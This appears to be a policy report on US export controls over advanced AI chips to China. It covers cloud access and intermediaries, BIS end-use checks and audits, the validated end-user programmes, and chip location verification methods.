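How a cloud company's chips are used depends on its customers, who can arrive long after officials approve the export. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) cited a media report that at least one Chinese organisation of concern had got around the October 2022 controls by renting controlled chips from a cloud provider, without having to import any itself.

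The list of remote users in a licence application cannot include customers who sign up later, and a customer that looks civilian may also be working for someone else. A small software company could rent chips to build a commercial image-recognition product, then win a PLA contract and adapt the same program to identify ships. The cloud provider might see only that the company was using more computing time.

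The November 2026 rule on remote access partly addresses the problem by covering later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to these changes even if the company holding the chips was not involved in the original export. A data centre can usually find out where a customer is headquartered more easily than whether it has military plans. But the rule applies only above its threshold, so it does not identify a small military tenant.

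### Suppliers and universities as intermediaries

The PLA can also obtain chips as part of a finished product. A military unit orders an AI system, and a university or private company wins the contract. The winner buys a server from an ordinary distributor, installs its software and delivers the whole system. The chip seller deals with the distributor and may never learn about the contract.

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, documented this kind of purchasing before the chip controls began. It examined thousands of public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. The military obtained the chips through intermediaries, including dummy corporations, according to Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path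 to AI Superiority* (2022).

The study found that the PLA often bought ready-made AI systems from universities and private companies, purchases that US restrictions on military end users did not easily cover. It judged that controls on particular end users were "likely insufficient" because regulators would struggle to track the chips and identify so many possible suppliers. The study described its view of military access as limited, and eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* points out that classified purchases might show a different mix of chips.

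Private companies and universities were still winning AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. CSET's data on those contracts do not show how many of the winners supplied American hardware, because the data do not track chips.

These buyers are harder to assess because they can take on military work after officials approve a licence. BIS licences typically last four years, while many of the PLA's AI requests had deadlines of three to six months. A university with no military work when its licence was approved could complete eight consecutive six-month projects for the PLA before the licence expired. That work might make it a military end user, but BIS could act only if it learned about the contracts.

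### Transfer after delivery

Sometimes a civilian buyer receives an item lawfully and later hands it to the military. In 2020, CSIS cited recent examples in which American companies legally exported aviation and naval technologies to commercial customers, who then illegally transferred them. It did not name the companies or explain how the transfers happened. BIS's unnamed enforcement cases support the general claim but do not show how common such transfers are.

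CSIS attributed part of the risk to a legal power to make Chinese companies hand over products. Kania and Laskai found no statute that explicitly creates such a duty, but a company may still transfer an item for money or under pressure from Chinese officials. A licensing official reviewing the original sale would need to predict these later decisions, which the buyer itself may not expect.

Reselling AI chips within China requires a licence, so BIS has grounds to punish an unauthorised transfer, but it has to find out about the transfer by other means.

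### Models trained on civilian chips

A buyer can keep every chip in its own data centre and still produce something that the military uses, as the DeepSeek case illustrates. In a January 2026 letter to Howard Lutnick, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. He said the PLA had later acquired the resulting technology.

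The letter drew on documents about Nvidia's activities in 2024. According to the documents, DeepSeek's R1 model owed its performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for Nvidia's H800 chip (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China and sold it there before the US put it under export controls in 2023 (The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Those sales therefore did not go through the licence review that advanced chips now require.

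Reviewers might well have approved DeepSeek as a buyer anyway. The House Select Committee on China (2026) acknowledged that the company had looked like a civilian research laboratory, that it was not on any US blacklist, and that nothing in its public record marked it as a military contractor. Moolenaar accepted that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner.

The committee says that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only later. At least some military use could have a less sinister explanation, because DeepSeek publishes models for anyone to download and the PLA can use them without the company's help. Military use of such a model does not prove that DeepSeek lied about its plans or worked for the PLA when it bought the chips. But a licensing official faces a similar problem either way, because even a truthful account of DeepSeek's business in 2024 would not have revealed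 who would later use its models.

The January 2026 rule restricts the transfer of models trained on rented H200s, which shows that BIS recognises the risk. But a model is much easier to copy than a chip. Revoking a developer's licence may stop further chip deliveries, but the PLA would still have access to any model the developer had already published.

### Whether the military needs too few chips to stop

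One objection to both refusal and review is that the military may need very few chips. The 97 in CSET's records from 2020 are too few to support an estimate of total demand, but the prices of more recent contracts allow a rough comparison. The PLA's AI-related contracts with published prices in 2023 and 2024 added up to $535.5 million. If the winners had spent all of that on chips at an assumed $30,000 each, they could have bought:

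$535,500,000 ÷ $30,000 = 17,850 chips

That is about 2% of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, and 13% of the median estimate for chips smuggled there in 2024 alone. Actual purchases must have been much smaller, because the contracts also paid for staff, software, drones and other equipment. On these figures, smugglers could have supplied all the chips for the PLA's published AI projects even if BIS had refused nearly every licence.

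The objection is strong for small projects, such as a program that detects ships in satellite images, but weaker for work that needs thousands of chips in one place. DeepSeek has said it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. A military laboratory would find it harder to smuggle, connect and maintain a cluster of that size than to buy a few servers, and it could not openly ask Nvidia for technical support. Classified projects may also need far more computing power than the published contracts suggest.

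But even 2,048 chips would be less than 3% of a single licence for 75,000, so a reviewer would have to find a small military share of a very large civilian order. Refusing the licence removes that source of chips but does not stop the PLA from using Chinese processors or smuggled American ones.

### Whether end use is the wrong question

Whether a particular buyer is civilian matters less if the United States wants to limit China's total computing power. Gregory Allen described the 2022 controls this way in a CSIS paper that year, arguing that Washington was "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry". On this view, 75,000 chips for an honest video company are a problem because they help China's AI industry grow, even if the PLA never uses them.

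Fusion strengthens this argument. The PLA can download civilian models and hire the engineers and companies that build them, so a larger civilian industry gives it more to draw on. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick used evidence from PLA procurement documents to argue for broader limits as Congress prepared to discuss new chip bills in April 2026. Their argument does not depend on identifying which chip buyer will later win a military contract.

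American policy does not consistently aim to limit total computing power. The January 2026 rule caps exports of a chip at half of US shipments, which limits quantity whoever the buyers are. But it also screens for military users, and the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which would count the same as language models if only total computing power mattered.

Officials could reasonably try both to keep chips from military users and to limit China's total computing power, since a national limit on quantity would still allow some chips to reach a weapons laboratory. Reviewing end users can reduce direct sales to known military organisations, but it cannot limit total computing power if officials approve every buyer that appears civilian. With a quantity limit, officials would not have to predict each buyer's behaviour, but they would have to decide how much computing power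 China could safely have and estimate how much it already gets from its own factories, smugglers and data centres abroad.

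## How end-use checks in China work and what they miss

An end-use check is a visit by US officials, before or after shipment, to confirm that a buyer is genuine and uses the item as declared. Such visits are officials' main way of verifying how an approved Chinese buyer uses American goods. Visits in mainland China need the cooperation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, which has not always given it.

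### Checks before and after shipment

Officers carry out a pre-licence check while BIS is considering an application. They find out whether the buyer exists and is a plausible user of the item, and a bad result can stop the sale. They carry out a post-shipment verification after delivery, when they can inspect the item itself but can no longer stop the sale. According to the Commerce Department, BIS can check both licensed goods and goods that needed no licence.

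Nearly all checks now take place after shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, lists 1,840 completed checks in 73 countries, of which only 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications. A pre-licence check could expose a company like New Matrix, with its empty registered office, before it received anything, though many applicants presumably sell to buyers that BIS already knows.

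### The Chinese end-user statement

Before any visit, US officials may have an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The statement lists the importer, the exporter, the end user, the end use, and a description of the goods with their quantity and value. A ministry official signs it and adds the ministry's seal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*, the section of the EAR on these documents, requires a statement for any computer that needs a licence for China, whatever its price, so even a single AI server would need one. Most other listed goods need a statement only above $50,000. Exporters may not split an order into several applications to avoid the requirement, and nobody may alter a statement after the ministry issues it.

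The statement can help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) get access, because a ministry that has vouched for a buyer cannot easily claim later to know nothing about it. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) proposed requiring statements for more kinds of goods, partly to make end-use checks easier to arrange.

The statement is weak evidence that a buyer has no military ties, because Christopher Ford's objection to relying on Chinese promises also applies to it. Goods destined for Hong Kong do not need a statement.

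### A check from start to finish

A check begins in Washington, where an export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. A supervisor approves the specialist's choice of what to check.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined this process for controls on Russia and Belarus. The auditors interviewed eight specialists and found that they chose targets in different ways. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say whether they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

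Once a supervisor has approved the target, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence and its conditions, the shipping papers and a description of the product. For a buyer in mainland China, BIS also asks the Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit. The two sides then agree on a date, so the buyer usually knows officers are coming. A company that has moved its chips may have weeks to prepare an explanation or bring them back.

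An export control officer, a BIS enforcement official posted abroad, normally makes the visit. The officer confirms that the company is genuine and received the goods, and checks whether it has used them up or re-exported them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating, but a supervisor in Washington makes the final decision.

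| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item in line with the licence and US rules | Nothing further |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Add the buyer to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer or the item was missing | Add the buyer to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

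The watch list flags buyers whose later applications licensing staff should examine more closely. This is useful because, according to the Senate subcommittee, BIS's enforcement staff lack the resources to examine every application in detail.

The public Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed party, and they must get a written statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Advanced AI chips for China already need a licence, so listing a buyer would mainly warn the officials reviewing the application.

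About a quarter of checks end with an unfavourable or unverified rating, according to the Senate subcommittee. The May audit found a slightly lower share among 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, where 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified:

(38 + 94) ÷ 676 = 19.5%

BIS cited this figure as proof that its checks work. The checks did find suspicious buyers, but staff did not always act on the results. In 15 of the 94 unverified cases, staff never put the buyer on the watch list, and in another 23 they took more than a year to do so. The longest delay was 706 days. One company gave a Hong Kong address that it did not occupy and did not reply to BIS's request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody at BIS nominated it.

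### China's cooperation since the 1990s

The US government began large-scale checks in the late 1990s, when Congress required the Commerce Department to verify high-performance computers after export to a group of countries that included China. Chinese officials resisted inspections on their territory as a breach of sovereignty, and in 1998 the two governments agreed on terms for limited visits.

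In April 2004, China's vice minister of commerce and the US under secretary who led BIS exchanged letters on stronger procedures for visits before licensing and after shipment. BIS said in 2006 that this understanding had helped trade by making the agency more confident in Chinese buyers. But China could still delay a visit or decline to schedule it.

Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a Senate subcommittee that by October 2022 China had not allowed a check in more than two years (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024). But a rule BIS issued that month removed nine Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because BIS had been able to verify them (*Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2022). Seven had been on the list only since February 2022, according to the law firm Akin Gump's guide, *BIS Announces Significant Changes to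 How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. It is therefore hard to accept that checks had stopped completely. BIS may have gained access to the organisations shortly before the rule came out, or Kurland may have meant routine access.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the first broad chip controls, BIS also set two deadlines for governments that hold up checks:

1. If BIS asks for a check and cannot carry it out within 60 days, it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
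2. If another 60 days pass after the listing without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

Suppose BIS asked to visit a Shanghai data centre on 1 March. The first deadline would fall on 30 April and, if BIS listed the company that day, the second would fall on 29 June. The company could lose access to most American goods about four months after the request, even if it had been willing to let officers in. The interagency committee that controls the Entity List would first have to vote to add the company.

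BIS amended the EAR so that a company can now qualify for the Entity List because its government persistently prevents an end-use check, which BIS treats as a significant risk in itself. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the purpose was to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). The policy punishes companies for a decision they may not control, but it gives them a strong reason to press the ministry to schedule the check.

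BIS added 31 organisations in China to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. In the following year it completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Kurland, who credited the deadlines. Axelrod gave the same explanation in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

China also began lifting its Covid restrictions about two months after BIS set the deadlines, and Axelrod later said the improvement began when the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The deadlines probably helped, since they put named companies at risk, but some visits might have resumed without them. Cooperation was still incomplete in 2023, when Kurland reported that BIS added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List because it could not schedule timely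 checks on them.

BIS approved 238 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2023 and 174 in 2024, a fall of 27%. These figures include some checks that BIS never carried out, so they cannot be compared with the 130 checks completed in China. BIS's annual report for 2025 does not give a separate figure for China.

The deadlines' effect also depends on BIS's willingness to use the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 32 organisations to the list in September 2025, 23 of them in China, for reasons that included evading end-use checks. The long pause in new Chinese listings after October 2025 gives Chinese officials less reason to take the second deadline seriously.

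A recent law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on licence applications and end-use checks for companies that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List and are in China or another embargoed country, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The reports would generally leave out checks on the approved H200 buyers, because those buyers cannot be on either list.

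### The June 2026 audit

The most detailed public evidence on checks in China is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers efforts to combat military-civil fusion. The auditors examined all 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong that the bureau (BIS) approved between October 2019 and September 2024. They checked whether BIS carried out the verifications on time and took the required steps against potential violators.

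| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,638 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,607 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,636 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,013 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,266 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,563 |

The last column makes coverage look worse than it was. The export figures include all kinds of goods, and BIS pointed out in its reply to the May audit that most US exports are outside its authority or carry little risk. A fairer measure would compare verifications with shipments of sensitive goods, but the auditors did not publish that number.

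The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications, or 15%, were still open in BIS's case management system months or years after approval. BIS had never carried out 23 of these. The goods involved were worth $1,750,091, and the auditors considered them of concern for reasons such as national security or possible military users. BIS had the descriptions of the goods removed from the public version of the audit, so readers cannot tell whether any were chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1.75 million would buy only 58 H200s.

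The other 76 were late. Specialists are supposed to submit a favourable result to their supervisor within 10 days of receiving it from the officer, and an unfavourable or unverified result within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year:

| Time open | Verifications |
|---|---|
| Less than a year | 38 |
| 1–2 years | 30 |
| 2–3 years | 4 |
| 3–4 years | 2 |
| 4–5 years | 2 |

Officers had visited the buyers in most of these cases, but BIS did not use the results. Because of the delays, specialists failed to open investigative leads for five verifications and failed to add Chinese parties to the watch list for 13. Those parties could have applied to buy more American goods without the extra scrutiny that a bad result should bring.

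The auditors blamed poor supervision. The case management system could not alert anyone to overdue checks, so supervisors had to open each record to look for them. BIS managers learned about the 99 cases only from the audit. BIS then flagged the buyers in the 23 missed cases for closer scrutiny. It also added the parties in the 13 cases to the watch list, opened leads on them, or did both.

The inspector general concluded that BIS had "not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China and Hong Kong, and made two recommendations:

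- BIS should set up quality controls so that supervisors routinely follow each verification from approval to closure. They should confirm that specialists notify the officers, submit results on time and open any necessary investigations.
- Those supervisors should then report to the assistant secretary for export enforcement on the status of every approved verification and on the action taken after bad results.

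BIS accepted both recommendations but rejected the wording of the conclusion, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The objection is reasonable, since the conclusion was broad and the auditors did not assess investigations, prosecutions or seizures. They replied that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted.

BIS also said it was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses". Most of the audit period was under President Biden, but roughly the first 15 months were in President Trump's first term. An inspector general's report from March 2020 had already criticised BIS for selecting checks inconsistently and leaving some open for years.

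The audit period ended more than a year before BIS began approving H200 sales, so the audit does not cover those licences. The approvals gave BIS far more to verify in China, and it was still planning the new controls when it replied to the audit in May 2026.

### Staff and money

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in December 2024, according to the Senate subcommittee. In January 2024, two officers were in Beijing and one was in Hong Kong. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025. If there were still 11 officers, they averaged 147 checks each, or nearly three a week. Agents based in the United States cover other countries on short trips, often making 25 to 30 checks in a week. At that speed they can confirm that a company exists, but they have little time to examine a large data centre.

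Language is another constraint. A former BIS official told congressional staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. This is one person's recollection, and BIS may have hired more speakers since. Officers who don't know Mandarin must rely on interpreters to question engineers or read a company's records.

The Senate subcommittee put BIS's budget at $191 million in 2024. According to Legis1, a political news service, the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, an increase of $215 million. That implies a budget of about $235 million for 2026, so the request would nearly double it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his enforcement unit was "overburdened" and that the money would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

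Only some of the new staff will visit buyers abroad, because enforcement officers also investigate companies and smugglers in the United States. In May the inspector general recommended that BIS estimate how many high-risk shipments it should verify, but BIS declined, saying an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. BIS is right that a quota could reward quick, shallow visits, but without an estimate Congress cannot judge whether the new staff would be enough.

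More money would help BIS choose better targets for its checks and follow up on the results. But the number of visits would still depend partly on the Chinese government, because more money would not give officers the right to enter a Chinese data centre.

### What an officer can and cannot see

A visit works best for checking simple physical facts. An officer can see whether a company occupies its registered address, whether it has the buildings and electricity to run the chips it ordered, and whether the serial numbers on the servers match the shipping papers.

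Checking every server in a large order would take weeks. H200s usually come eight to a server, so a licence for 75,000 chips covers 9,375 servers. At one minute each, an officer would need 156 hours, or about 20 working days. A random sample is quicker. If the company had diverted 3% of the servers, holding about 2,250 chips, an officer who checked 100 servers chosen at random from the full list would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had diverted only 1%, or about 750 chips, the chance would fall to 64%.

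Sampling can catch a large diversion without a full count, but only if the officer chooses which servers to inspect and the company cannot substitute others. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case would have been such a substitution.

It is much harder to check who uses the chips, and for what, than to confirm that every chip is in place. A server looks the same whether it is training a shopping assistant or a program that identifies ships for a missile unit. The company could show the officer its customer records and computing logs, but it keeps those records itself and may not know its remote users' real purposes.

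A favourable rating also applies only to the time of the visit. The buyer can resell chips or take on a military customer a month later. Repeat visits would reduce this risk. Private audits and electronic location checks could cover some of the time between visits.

The result of an end-use check can quickly go out of date, as with the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong in November 2026. An officer who counted them there could confirm that they were in storage, but not what their owners would do with them. Once the chips moved to data centres on the mainland, BIS would need the Ministry of Commerce to arrange another visit.

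## Approved-buyer schemes, audits and chip location checks

BIS could rely less on individual visits by vetting a buyer thoroughly once and then holding it to ongoing obligations, or by checking a chip's location over a network. It has tried the first approach since 2007 through its validated end-user (VEU) programme, which approves buyers in advance to receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. The second approach exists as a prototype, but the January 2026 rule does not require it.

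### The 2007 programme

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the programme in June 2007, in the same rule that first required licences for military end uses in China. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which buyers qualify. Its main considerations are whether a buyer:

- has a record of purely civilian work
- has followed US export rules
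- is able to meet the programme's requirements
- agrees to on-site reviews by US officials
- has relationships with other companies that affect the risk

The committee has 30 days to decide after its members receive a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Approval covers only items that suit the buyer's business, so a chemical factory could not use it to get chipmaking equipment. Approved buyers must certify that they will use the items for civilian purposes at approved sites, and must keep records for US officials to inspect. Suppliers no longer need a licence, or a Chinese End-User Statement, for each sale to an approved buyer.

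Unlike a presumption of denial, the programme rewards companies for staying civilian. BIS said companies with good civilian records would get better access to American technology than their competitors.

BIS approved the first five members in October 2007. They had imported about $54.3 million of American goods under licence in 2006, or 18% of licensed US exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. They had accounted for 150 licences between 2002 and 2006.

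One of the five was the contract chipmaker SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020, citing evidence of its dealings with China's military-industrial complex. The original approval may have been reasonable, since SMIC's customers and American policy could both have changed in the intervening 13 years. But a company's clean record when it joins is weak evidence of who its customers will be a decade later, so the programme depends heavily on what officials can check afterwards.

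### Doubts about the first members

Critics questioned two of the other early members within months. *In China We Trust?* (Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, 2008) traced the ownership of Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, a chipmaker, to China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that made military equipment. The US Justice Department had called another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries a "technology procurement arm" of the PLA. The second company, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, belonged jointly to AVIC I, a state-owned maker of fighters and bombers, and the American companies Boeing and Hexcel.

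The Wisconsin Project also explained how a member could cheat by ordering more of an item than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. US officials would not review the order beforehand, and the supplier's annual report might reach them long after the transfer. The only penalty might be losing VEU status.

The Wisconsin Project's evidence concerned the two companies' parents and those parents' other subsidiaries. It did not show that either company had diverted anything, so it supported a closer look at ownership more strongly than a finding of misuse.

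Officials also had trouble arranging the on-site reviews. In the month that BIS approved the first members, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The ministry later asked BIS not to approve more members until the two governments had agreed on terms for reviews. *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no such agreement and no finished procedures, and that its officer in Beijing did not know how a review would work.

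As a stopgap, BIS tried to use the 2004 understanding on end-use visits, which relied on End-User Statements. In April 2008 it asked the first five members to obtain these statements, which the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. Some suppliers decided to keep using ordinary licences. By June, only one of the three members approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any through the programme, and about 6% of US exports of such equipment to China had gone through it since October 2007.

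GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until BIS had an agreement and procedures. The Commerce Department disagreed, saying the 2004 understanding was enough. According to a post on an export law blog (Burns 2008), BIS later said it had been able to check sites in China, but conceded that it might suspend the programme if the two sides did not formalise the procedures.

The programme continued, and its list of approved buyers in China grew to include an AMD subsidiary in 2010, the chipmaker CSMC in 2011, and Intel's Dalian factory and the Chinese equipment maker AMEC in 2013.

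### Why Samsung and SK Hynix lost their status

VEU status became much more valuable after October 2022, when new controls threatened to cut off foreign-owned chip factories in China from American equipment. BIS first gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver. In 2023 it expanded their VEU approvals so that they could keep supplying their Chinese factories, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025). BIS said at the time that it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies.

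The Trump administration reversed this decision. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and said requiring licences would put the companies "on par with their competitors". BIS planned to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades.

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended validated end-user status for the Samsung and SK Hynix factories, and for the Dalian factory that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, effective 31 December 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its Nanjing factory that day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

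BIS objected to the advantage the factories had over competitors and to the growth of advanced production in China. It did not publicly accuse the factories of diverting equipment. A buyer can therefore lose its approval because American aims have changed, even if it passes every test of trustworthiness.

Samsung and SK Hynix now need US licences every year to install American equipment in their Chinese factories, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. BIS expected the change to add 1,000 applications a year, about 3% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025.

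Annual licences let officials reconsider each factory, but the companies cannot be sure of getting equipment the following year. Kommersant reports that both companies are still upgrading their factories to make more advanced memory chips, and that Samsung says it is working closely with Washington. This seems to conflict with BIS's refusal to license upgrades, unless officials have relaxed that position or the companies are using equipment that needs no US licence.

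Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC's etching machines about two years ago for possible use in China, according to sources cited in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026). AMEC itself was still on the VEU list in 2024 and was approved to receive certain American components.

### The 2024 version for data centres

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version of the programme for data centres that want AI chips. It is open to data centres in countries where those chips need a licence, except countries under US arms embargoes, so data centres in China cannot join. Its duties still show what BIS can ask of a buyer that it intends to trust for years:

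| | General programme (2007) | Data-centre programme (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Where members can be | China and, later, India | Countries where AI chips need a licence, except those under US arms embargoes |
| Role of the host government | Officials consider its export controls | Officials also consider whether it has given assurances about safe and secure use |
| Customers | No general duty to list them | A list with the application, updated twice a year |
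| Stock of items | Records open to review | An inventory report twice a year |
| Use of items | Certified as civilian in China | A report twice a year on how the computing power is used |
| On-site reviews | Yes | Yes |

Applicants must also describe their physical security, cybersecurity, staff access and dealings with parties on US restricted lists. BIS can add conditions, such as a cap on the computing power a member provides to companies from countries of concern. BIS expected only ten applications.

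Unlike the list in an H200 licence application, the twice-yearly customer list covers customers who sign up after approval. But a report for January to June is due on 15 July, so a customer could rent chips in January, finish a five-month project for the PLA and leave before BIS saw its name. The data centre also writes the report itself, so officials would need access to its records to check it.

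### Ten ways to check a chip or its user

BIS could apply similar duties more widely, but it would need ways to check what companies told it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten methods that could be ready within about a year. They rate each for how reliably it would detect violations and how much access it needs:

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
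|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Inspections through fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response-delay checks | Location | High | Not invasive |
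| Stricter customer screening | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer screening | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of rented computing power | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Three of the six methods for checking location are rated high, but none of the four for checking users or uses is rated above medium. This seriously limits case-by-case review, because a Chinese company can help the PLA without moving any chips.

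The researchers based the ratings on judgement rather than tests. The high rating for response-delay checks looks generous. A high rating is supposed to mean that a method is hard for even well-resourced, state-linked organisations to evade, but Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways such an organisation might evade these checks.

### How response delay limits a chip's location

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. A check would work as follows:

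1. The manufacturer updates the chip's software so that it can answer location checks using a secret cryptographic key that identifies that particular chip.
2. The manufacturer or another trusted organisation sets up "landmark" servers at known locations near major data centres.
3. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a timer.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
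5. The landmark confirms the signature, stops the timer and works out how far away the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the one-way distance is at most half of what the signal could cover in the measured time:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Suppose that a landmark in Singapore checks a chip in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia and gets an answer in 5 milliseconds:

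200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 750 kilometres away. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip cannot be there.

A slow response reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond could be in China, or in Malaysia on a congested network. Officials could use a slow response as grounds for an inspection, but not as proof of smuggling.

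Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. If the network served only the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, the higher landmark estimate would come to about $14 per chip per year, which is trivial for a chip that costs about $30,000.

Researchers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has said it is developing its own, reportedly starting with the Blackwell generation. The H200, which is licensed for export to China, belongs to the same generation as the H100, so location checks should be technically possible on it too. Nvidia would have to extend its software to cover it.

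Someone trying to evade the check could slow a chip's answers to hide its location, or use a fast private fibre line so that a distant chip answered as quickly as officials would expect from the approved site. Setting the permitted delay close to the physical minimum would make the fibre line harder to use this way. An attacker who took control of a landmark could evade the check more effectively by falsifying the measurements.

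The method also works only when a chip is running and connected to a network. It could not have located the 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong.

Location checks are better suited to catching smuggling from Southeast Asia than to supervising licensed buyers in China. A chip that answers in 1 millisecond could be up to 100 kilometres away, a distance that covers most of a large city. A landmark in Beijing therefore could not be used to distinguish a chip in Baidu's data centre from one in a military laboratory across town, and the Chinese government could close the landmark or interfere with it. A landmark in Hong Kong, about 2,000 kilometres from Beijing, could not show which city in eastern China a chip was in, even with a perfect measurement.

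### Asking for chips back

Officials could instead choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate, where staff would inspect and return them. Owners would have to ship the chips within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring them back from another country. Unlike a response-delay check, this method would work for chips in storage.

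Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden of sample checks would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. A 1% sample of a 75,000-chip order would still require 750 requests, so BIS would probably have to take smaller samples. The agency would also need a register of serial numbers and owners, and staff trained to spot chips with false labels.

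### Screening customers and checking the screening

High-risk sales would require stricter customer screening. The exporter would collect the buyer's ownership records, the names of its executives and main shareholders, the addresses where it would use the chips and a statement of their intended use. Specialist software would then check the names against US restricted lists and search public records for hidden connections.

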